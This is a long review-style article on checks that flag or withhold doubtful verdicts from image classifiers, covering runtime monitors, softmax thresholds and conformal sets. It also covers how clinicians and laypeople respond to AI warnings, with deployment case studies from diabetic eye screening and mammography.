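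When an image belongs to a new class, any answer the network gives is wrong, so every rejection is justified. In tests with new classes, the perfect detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. With altered images and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and 80.4% of the same photographs after moderate brightening. A clinic's network that performed like this on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 overexposed photographs would make 63 errors on the first group and 196 on the second. A perfect detector of overexposure would reject the whole second group, which would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also discard 804 correct answers.

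It is also easier to tell whether an answer is wrong than whether a brightened photograph has become unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend scoring every check by the errors it catches. Of the six real checks they compared, a box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not show when they scored the checks on detecting unfamiliar images. They also improved box monitors slightly by leaving out the training images that the network itself misclassifies. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

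Spratling (2023) notes in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that the usual scores for detecting unknown classes ignore whether the accepted images are labelled correctly. A model that rejected every image from an unknown class and labelled the rest at random would score highly. Researchers also often set a separate threshold for each collection of unknown images, whereas a clinic has to choose one threshold before it knows what kinds of unknown images it will receive.

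### Rerunning two published checks

Most published figures for a check come from the people who invented it. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of two tools, SelfChecker and DeepInfer. SelfChecker compares the network's answer with the answers inferred from its inner layers. DeepInfer uses the network's weights to derive conditions on the input.

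SelfChecker passed the test, though its inventors had supplied only one network to rerun. That network classified 10,000 small photographs and got 1,955 wrong. SelfChecker caught 1,251 of the errors, or 64%, and raised false alarms on 239 of the 8,045 correct answers, or 3%. The error rate among accepted answers fell from 19.6% to 8.3%, a much larger improvement than the runway checks achieved. Checking took about a seventh of a second per photograph, which would not delay a nurse. The photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so the test did not measure how well SelfChecker would work with a new camera.

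The DeepInfer results matched the published ones for two prediction tasks, diabetes and house prices, but not for the other two, bank marketing and credit risk. The supplied programs differed from model to model, and some read in values calculated earlier. The published tables also seemed to swap correct and incorrect predictions. For one diabetes model, one table listed 119 correct predictions, and another appeared to list the same 119 as errors.

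Some of the rerun results were very poor. For one credit model, DeepInfer marked 152 of 200 predictions as wrong when only two were. For a bank model with 393 errors, it marked none.

DeepInfer stopped with an error message when given images, and SelfChecker did the same when given tables. Pinconschi and colleagues modified each tool to run on the other's kind of data, and added a third tool, Prophecy, which two of the team had helped to develop. Prophecy learns rules that link values inside the network to right and wrong answers.

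The researchers compared the three tools by calculating the correlation between each tool's alarms and the actual errors. A perfect check scores 1 and random alarms score 0. The nurse's check, with 50 errors caught, 30 missed and 100 false alarms, would score 0.39. On tables, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31, though each tool's score varied widely from model to model. On the photographs, Prophecy scored only 0.06, but it reached 0.50 after the researchers balanced the right and wrong examples it learned from.

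These averages are not a reliable way to rank the tools, because the counts behind them are inconsistent. One of the bank models made 202 errors on 1,058 test cases, but the published results imply 648 errors in the DeepInfer test, 538 in the SelfChecker test and 232 in the Prophecy test, although all three cover 1,058 cases. In the rerun of SelfChecker on photographs, the counts do add up to the network's 1,955 errors. A hospital choosing between these tools would have to test them itself.

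### Why better classifiers bring more false alarms

In its inventors' own tests, SelfChecker caught about 60% of errors and raised false alarms on about 2% of correct answers. How often such an alarm is right depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate, $s$ the share of errors the check catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

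$$\frac{\varepsilon s}{\varepsilon s + (1-\varepsilon) f}.$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.02$, 10,000 cases would give the following results:

| Classifier's error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 180 | 77% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 200 | 3% |

The check performs equally well in all three rows, but a better classifier leaves fewer errors to catch, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. For 77% of the alarms to be right when the classifier's error rate is 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.18%.

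If a maker quotes only the first two figures, 60% and 2%, a clinic therefore can't work out how many of its alarms will be false. It also needs the classifier's error rate on its own patients. A check looks better when researchers test it on a weak classifier, because more of its alarms are right. On the runway images, random alarms would have been right 20% of the time, because the classifier got 20% of the images wrong.

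### Combining nine measures

If single checks miss many errors, a combination might catch more. In their 2026 paper on monitors for black-box classifiers, Khokhar and colleagues present SPROUT, a program that combines up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure:

- Two use the classifier's scores: the top score, and the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the classes.
- Two ask whether the input resembles the training data. One counts the values outside their usual range, and the other measures how well a small network can reconstruct the input from a compressed version.
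- One finds the most similar training examples and asks whether the classifier gives them the same class.
- Four rely on other classifiers, for example by checking whether they agree with the main one.

A further model, the adjudicator, uses these measurements to accept or reject the answer. It learns to do this from the errors of many classifiers on other datasets, so a buyer can apply it to a new classifier without retraining the adjudicator. The measurements still require some of the buyer's data.

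The team used 31 tabular datasets, on subjects such as network intrusions and failing hard drives, and four collections of photographs. For the photographs, they trained the adjudicator on three collections and tested it on the fourth. On food photographs, SPROUT reduced one network's errors from 16.7% of images to 3.3%. It caught almost all the errors on small photographs of ten kinds of object, but only a few on flowers and faces.

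SPROUT's most striking result was on network traffic data. A simple classifier (logistic regression) was wrong on 22.63% of the cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its answers, including all the wrong ones, so it withheld only about one correct answer per 10,000 cases. In another test on network data, SPROUT rejected about as many answers as the classifier got wrong, but many of the rejected answers were correct and many errors remained.

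The strong results may come largely from the other classifiers. For photographs, agreement with five other networks had by far the most influence on the adjudicator, with a weight of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the top score. For tables, the other classifiers included some of the best methods available. If strong classifiers are correcting a weak one's errors, a developer could instead use the strong ones from the start, or let all of them vote.

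Khokhar and colleagues tested each classifier with and without SPROUT. They did not compare SPROUT with a vote among the same classifiers or with a simple threshold on the top score, so their tests do not show how much the nine measures add to these methods, which need less computation. SPROUT also makes classification four to five times slower, which would hardly matter in a clinic but could in a car.

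### The plain softmax score is hard to beat

Comparing checks with a simple threshold matters because elaborate checks often perform worse than the threshold. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested checks from four research fields whose methods had rarely been compared. They used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and images of body tissue, and two types of network. The tests included ordinary images, damaged images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes.

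Each check's score is the average error rate among the accepted answers across every possible confidence threshold, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gives four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates for accepting the one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average 6%. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. A check that makes the classifier itself less accurate also gets a worse score.

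No method consistently beat the top softmax score. Either that score or its average over 50 runs with dropout was best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. Three error-detection methods designed by other researchers struggled to beat these baselines, even on the datasets those researchers had used.

One of these methods, ConfidNet, adds a small network that learns to estimate the score of the true class. Its inventors reported that it ranked answers better than dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so a nurse using that version would receive fewer wrong verdicts, and this outweighed the poorer ranking.

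Mahalanobis distance did better than the softmax score on many of the new classes, but it could do much worse on unfamiliar varieties of known classes. In one such test, its average error rate was 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for the softmax score. A clinic mainly worried about diseases missing from the training set might still want a distance check, but should not expect it to catch ordinary misses.

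The best available check can still be poor. For the older type of network, the average error rate with the top score was 1.0% on ordinary tissue images and 14.3% on images that differed from the training set. With the newer type, dropout slightly improved the result on ordinary images but raised the average error rate from 6% to 30% on the images that differed. A maker who tested only on ordinary images would have chosen the version with dropout.

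Jaeger and colleagues also found that many researchers may have compared their checks with a needlessly weak baseline. Computers usually store scores with about seven significant digits. If the raw outputs of a two-class network differ by 20 for one photograph and by 30 for another, both top scores round to exactly 1, and the scores no longer show which answer is less certain. For one very accurate network, storing the scores with more digits raised the probability that a right answer outranked a wrong one from 86% to 95%. This improvement takes almost no extra work and is larger than the gain reported for many new checks.

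### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies have mostly confirmed that the softmax score is hard to beat. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a network that correctly classified 92.4% of a sample of 1,000 photographs, close to the accuracy of the nurse's classifier. The network's top score averaged 98.1%. The top score, the entropy and a combination of the two found errors almost equally well. Adding a distance between features made the combination worse, although the distance contained some information by itself. This was a single run with one network, but it agrees with what Shin and Kim found when they combined such distances with the softmax score.

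Shin and Kim designed their check, CANARY, to measure something the softmax score does not. Its gains were small for most networks and larger for those whose softmax scores were worse at ranking answers. A maker can therefore use ordinary labelled photographs to estimate how much CANARY would help before adding it.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also notes that careful evaluations have rarely found elaborate scores to be better at detecting errors than simple ones. It cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a check picked from a published ranking will suit its own cameras and patients.

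A threshold on the top score is a sensible starting point for catching ordinary errors. The hospital could then ask a specialist to grade several hundred of its own photographs and see whether any more elaborate check catches more errors for the same number of withheld verdicts. With an error rate of 8%, 500 photographs would contain only about 40 errors, so a check that caught 24 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate from 45% to 74%. With a sample of that size, the hospital could identify a useless check but could not tell which of two good checks was better.

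## Whether non-specialists act well on a warning

Even the better of two checks doesn't help a patient if the nurse ignores it. The check in the clinic withholds 50 of the classifier's 80 errors. If it showed those 50 verdicts with a warning instead, and the nurse still followed half of them, it would prevent only 25 errors. Researchers have tested how people respond to wrong answers, confidence scores, sets of answers and withheld answers. They mostly recruited doctors, or paid volunteers who labelled everyday pictures, so applying their results to the nurse takes some guesswork.

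### How often people follow a wrong answer

Automation bias first drew attention in aviation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who each rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

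| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group erred more than half the time. These figures may not carry over to a real clinic, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with 8% of the nurse's verdicts. People who rarely see errors may be either more alert to them or less.

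Wrong advice can make people miss disease or suspect it where there is none. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers found 71% of cancers normally but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers using an AI that marked harmless vessels as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change.

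*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of these cases wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. The advice came from human experts, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse, yet they followed it about as often. Users' stated trust in a classifier may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will do with its verdicts.

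Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in the diagnosis of skin lesions. The least experienced readers gained the most from good advice, but faulty advice misled readers at every level of experience.

People can also judge a case correctly and still act on an AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, trainee doctors graded breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. In 19.4% of the cases that they graded correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

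*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which laypeople could answer a question or decline. When AI advice was available, they declined far less often, and their confidence nearly doubled. In one version, they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so anyone less than 50% sure did better on average by declining. These incentives did not restore participants' willingness to decline.

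Unlike all these doctors, the nurse cannot read a retina and so has no evidence of their own to weigh against the verdict. Following it is therefore their only option, not a bias. A warning from a built-in check may be the first contrary evidence the nurse ever gets.

### Explanations and training as protection

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians a deliberately biased model and found that explanations did not significantly protect them from the model's wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with an explanation as well. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the AI's own accuracy of about 76%. Adding the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

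*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a more favourable result. It covers 106 radiologists and 117 physicians who were not specialists in the task, and the non-specialists benefited from explained advice. But the advice was correct, so the result does not show that an explanation would have revealed a mistake.

Another remedy, which Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), is to teach users how the system reasons. *NeuralSentinel* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gorricho and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that goes further by letting people attack a cancer detector themselves. The tool makes small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it, applies defences, and displays the units inside the network whose behaviour changed. Twenty people registered for a four-hour hackathon for experts and non-experts,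 where six of the 17 challenges used the tool. In one challenge, participants adjusted two settings of an attack to try to cause the most errors with the least visible change.

The participants found the tool easy to use and asked for some basic training beforehand. This shows little more than that people can operate such a tool. Nine of the 20 were researchers, and none was listed as a doctor or nurse. Nobody measured whether participants became better at recognising a wrong answer, and Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues say that 20 people are too few for a full validation. It is also unclear what the detector did, because the paper calls it a skin cancer detector but links to a collection of breast tissue images. Deliberate attacks are also a poor guide to the nurse's 80 errors, which happen without anyone tampering with the photographs.

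### Showing a number

The simplest design is to print the classifier's confidence next to its verdict. Dratsch recommended this too, and there is some reason to expect it to work. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so a low score from the classifier might have prompted some of them to look again.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a confidence score helped people decide when to trust a model but did not make the joint decisions of person and model more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves the decision only if the person can replace it with a better one. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that adding explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

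A displayed score can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants made a series of decisions with an AI that showed its confidence, and their confidence in their own judgement drifted towards the AI's. This continued when they went back to working alone. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, but a nurse gets none, because nobody tells the clinic that a patient it sent home had early retinopathy.

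Non-specialists who see a classifier's answer and confidence score can do worse than those with no help when the classifier is wrong, which is when a check matters most. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which 600 laypeople each labelled 16 photographs using a list of 1,000 classes. Some received no help, and others saw the classifier's top answer with its softmax score. Overall, help raised accuracy from 41% to 63%. But half of the photographs had blur, frost or similar damage, and the classifier got nearly all the hardest of these wrong. On one group of hard, damaged photographs, help lowered people's accuracy from 24% to 17%, and on another from 52% to 41%.

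A nurse who sees "Refer, 0.71" cannot tell from the number alone whether 0.71 is good enough to act on. That requires a threshold, which a clinic or manufacturer can set better in advance than a nurse can with a patient waiting. Once the threshold is set, the number adds little to the resulting instruction.

### Showing several possible answers

A conformal set lists more classes when the model is less certain. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such sets on 450 laypeople in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. The participants named objects shown for about a fifth of a second, recognised emotions in online comments, or sorted names into categories. One third had no help, one third saw the model's top three answers, and one third saw a conformal set. The top-three sets and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

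People given conformal sets did better than people given three fixed answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group. They seem to have used the size of the set as a signal, because they were most accurate when it contained a single answer. They also chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated reliability justified. However, conditions were easier than in most workplaces, because participants practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after each decision.

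The model alone still did better on two of the three tasks. It recognised 67.2% of the emotions, eight percentage points more than when people made the final choice.

Restricting that choice can help. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), a study in which 2,751 participants sorted photographs into 16 classes, found that people did better when they had to pick an answer from the prediction set than when they could also go outside it. Presumably, people who had that freedom rejected sets containing the right answer more often than they corrected sets that omitted it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that the restriction forces someone who would have been right alone to be wrong whenever the set omits the true class. Their method lets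 a designer limit how often this happens, but with some loss of average accuracy.

Long sets are harder to use. On the hardest damaged photographs in the 600-person experiment, the sets contained 91 classes on average. People given these sets were right 51% of the time, about the same as people with no help.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) objects that nobody has defined the best way for a person to use a prediction set. Choosing the most likely member is not always the safest way. If a mushroom app returns three species and one of them is poisonous, the forager can throw the mushroom away without deciding which species it is. This works only if the forager knows that the set can miss the true species, and even a 1% chance of that is high for a mushroom.

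### Warning about an answer or withholding it

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) directly compared a warning with a withheld answer. The researchers showed 198 laypeople 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI had been unsure about all 80, and the researchers chose them so that it was right on half of them, which made half of the warnings false alarms. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The middle two figures in the table follow from published averages.

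| Message with the photograph | Participants correct |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI's answer, no warning | about 57% |
| The AI's answer and a warning that it had deferred | about 59% |
| The warning alone, answer withheld | 61.9% |

The warning helped, perhaps because people looked harder, and it helped most when they were not shown the AI's answer. Without a warning, seeing the answer lowered people's scores by 8.7 points on photographs the AI had misjudged and raised them by 5.1 points on those it had judged correctly.

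These gains are small, and they have a limit that matters for the nurse. On the photographs the AI had misjudged, people who did not see its answer were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Withholding the answer kept the AI from misleading them but did not enable them to find a hidden animal.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested the effect of withholding an AI's doubtful predictions from 259 clinicians, using cases of acute respiratory failure. Patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition needed its own treatment. The clinicians first decided three cases without the AI. In six more, they saw either all its predictions or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The table covers the predictions the researchers marked as harmful.

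| | Treatment decisions correct | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Harmful prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Harmful prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding output removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed ones as when the AI misled them. They may have assumed that a disease missing from the AI's output was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that this did not follow. The disease that was in the output may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered all their lost accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with the software may not explain the difference.

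The check in this experiment was also much better than real ones. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and very few right ones.

The same misreading would be worse in the nurse's clinic. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors the check withholds are missed disease, and that 20 of the 100 correct verdicts it withholds are "refer". If the nurse takes every blank result as an all-clear, 50 people with disease go home, whereas only 30 of them would without the check. A screen that reads "no result: refer this patient" makes this mistake much less likely than one that reads "no result".

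Withholding answers can also affect how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two. Among self-rated experts, the share rose from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

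Self-rated experts apparently found constant advice tiring, while people who feel less sure of themselves may miss it when it is absent. All the advice was sound, however, and many participants had already chosen an equally good option, so switching often made no difference to decision quality.

### When most warnings are false

People who receive many alarms, most of them false, tend to stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which large numbers of recommendations led doctors to accept substantially fewer of them. They also cite a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments. Radiologists in two of the departments found the AI's advice so demanding to deal with that they stopped using it.

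Two thirds of the nurse's warnings are false, and a better classifier would raise that share. If the ophthalmologist reports back, the nurse will repeatedly hear that the classifier's verdict was right. If the nurse then starts to overrule half of the warnings, about 25 of the 50 errors the check had caught will go through, because nothing on the screen distinguishes true warnings from false ones. The clinic will have 55 errors instead of 30. An ophthalmologist who overruled half of the warnings after looking at the photographs again would probably let fewer errors through.

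Withholding the verdict leaves the nurse without one to rely on, so this design should stay effective longer than a warning. Staff could still get around it, for example by photographing the eye again until the classifier gives a verdict. The experiments described here lasted minutes rather than months, so they cannot show how quickly either design loses its effect.

### Which design suits which user

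For people who can judge the case themselves, the evidence favours a warning that leaves out the classifier's answer, at least until they have formed their own view. Bondi and colleagues' participants could see the photograph, and they did best when they got only the warning. When there are many classes, a short set of possible answers is a good alternative. A calibrated confidence score does these people little harm and may help them decide where to focus their attention, but little evidence shows that it makes them more accurate.

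A warning that says what is unusual may work better than a general one. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiment, people corrected the model more when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which a layperson can understand. An ophthalmologist would understand "unusual texture near the optic disc", but the nurse would not and could act only on messages such as "photograph too dark, take another".

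When users cannot judge a case themselves, the best design is probably to withhold the AI's verdict and tell them to refer the case to someone who can. The evidence for this is indirect. Wrong answers mislead the least experienced people most, and laypeople who don't see the AI's answer do no better than chance on the cases it gets wrong. No experiment covered here compared a warning with a withheld verdict and a fixed next step among people with no knowledge of the field. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, and a clinic would learn more from it than from another comparison of confidence scores.

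### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Many safety plans rely on a human in the loop, who reviews the machine's answers before anyone acts on them. Hyatt and Lee argue that this is not a solution because people often cannot easily understand the type or amount of data, they tend to trust predictions that seem authoritative, and constant monitoring cancels the benefit of automating the work. Five radiology societies express a milder doubt in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, noting that recent studies question the usual hope that the reader and the AI will catch each other's errors.

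There is also evidence that some reviewers can catch a model's errors. On ordinary Serengeti photographs, single volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would give 99.4%, so they often make different mistakes. Cresswell and colleagues' participants beat the model at naming objects, even though they saw each one only briefly. In Gaube and colleagues' study, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice.

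All of these people could judge the case for themselves, and the defence of human oversight depends on that ability. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer is a real but imperfect safeguard. A nurse who approves the AI's retinal verdicts without being able to judge the images does not provide that safeguard, although a clinic could easily record the approvals as checks. The nurse can still catch other failures, such as a photograph filed under the wrong patient's name or a smear on the lens.

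A built-in check weakens two of Hyatt and Lee's three objections. The ophthalmologist would review 150 photographs instead of 1,000, which keeps most of the benefit of automation. When the check withholds a verdict, there is also no authoritative answer to defer to. But the 30 errors the check missed would reach the nurse as ordinary verdicts, without review.

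## What happened when classifiers with checks were put to use

A few classifiers with checks have been used outside experiments. The best evidence comes from eye screening, where the users were much like the clinic nurse. For police work and school security, most of the evidence comes from cases that journalists reported because something had gone wrong. These cases can show how a check fails, but they can't show how often it fails.

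### Rejected photographs in American clinics

In 2017, ten American primary care practices tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. According to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye and who received four hours of training. The check was a separate program that judged the photographs before the diagnostic program saw them:

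1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye and submits all four.
2. Within seconds, the check reports whether they are good enough. If they are not, it indicates whether the problem is the area shown or the quality of the image.
3. The operator can make up to three attempts.
4. If all three fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can make three more.
5. If these fail too, the device reports "insufficient quality" and gives no verdict.

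The device gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 participants whose retinas experts graded for comparison. Only 64.7% of participants passed at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed eye drops. The device flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

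An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts used better photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also recruited patients less selectively. IDx, the device's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

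The device gave 90 wrong verdicts, 11% of the total. All were on photographs that had passed the check for blur and poor exposure, which cannot catch such errors.

Ten of the 33 people whose photographs the device rejected (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those who got a verdict. The difference could be due to chance, but the rejected group was no healthier than the rest. A clinic that treated "insufficient quality" as a negative result would have sent those ten people home. The trial did not test the fallback, because expert photographers were due to examine every participant anyway.

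### The same device without retries or eye drops

A German hospital later used IDx-DR with a different procedure. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 inpatients whose eyes trained assistants photographed in 2020 and 2021. The assistants did not use eye drops, which can be dangerous for some patients, and could not retake photographs once the device had rejected them. The device produced a result for 63.4% of patients and rejected the photographs of 26.1%. For the other 10.5%, the assistants could not take a full set of photographs.

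The German figure of 63.4% is close to the share of people who passed at the first attempt in the American trial. The patients and some of the cameras were different, but the comparison suggests that retries and eye drops explain much of the gap between the German 63% and the American 96%. Of the nurse's 1,000 patients, about 39 would get no result under the American procedure and about 366 under the German one.

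Ophthalmologists mostly agreed with the device's rejections and could grade the rejected photographs in only 5.1% of cases. The patients who got no result were older on average and had smaller pupils, and many were seriously ill. The assistants failed to get a full set of photographs for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The fallback in this study was unusually good, because an ophthalmologist examined nearly every patient two days later. An ordinary clinic would have to find appointments for a group that includes many of its most urgent cases.

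The operator's practice also mattered. On a medical student's first day with the camera, the device rejected 46.9% of the sets. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a 196-day break it rejected 18.8%. A clinic where several nurses take turns with the camera may therefore have more rejections than one where a single nurse uses it every day.

When the device did give a grade, it matched the ophthalmologist's in 54.2% of cases. It overstated the severity in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overstatement the safer error. That is true for the patient's eyesight, but overstatement also uses up specialist appointments.

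### When a fifth of the photographs fail

Google's eye-screening system had a similar check, and nurses in Thailand found it much harder to work with. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Previously, the nurses sent eye photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. The system was meant to give one in less than ten minutes.

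According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

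Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of these patients, or 2.7 million people, each year. If the system had rejected the images of a fifth of those people, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra patients a year. The check may have been right to reject those images, but the country did not have enough specialists to see the patients.

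During the study, the team stopped automatically referring patients whose images the software rejected. Instead, eye specialists reviewed those images together with the patients' medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A specialist can look at an image without the patient having to travel, and may be able to grade a photograph that the software cannot.

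*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for regional specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. The specialists read every image as a safety measure, so the study does not show how safe the system would be without them. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, unusable images or poor eyesight.

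Google's system has screened more than 600,000 patients in India for diabetic retinopathy. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked its results on a random sample of 4,537 patients. It detected severe or worse retinopathy with a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none of those patients got an all-clear. Brant and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring after release for all automated systems.

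### One radiologist or two

The strongest trial of routing cases by a model's own score comes from breast cancer screening, where the users are specialists. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The control group had the usual two readings without AI.

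Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. For 1,000 women, that means 1,120 readings instead of the 2,000 needed to read every mammogram twice, so radiologists read roughly one mammogram in eight twice and the rest once.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which is below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse by this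 measure, but does not show that it is better. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

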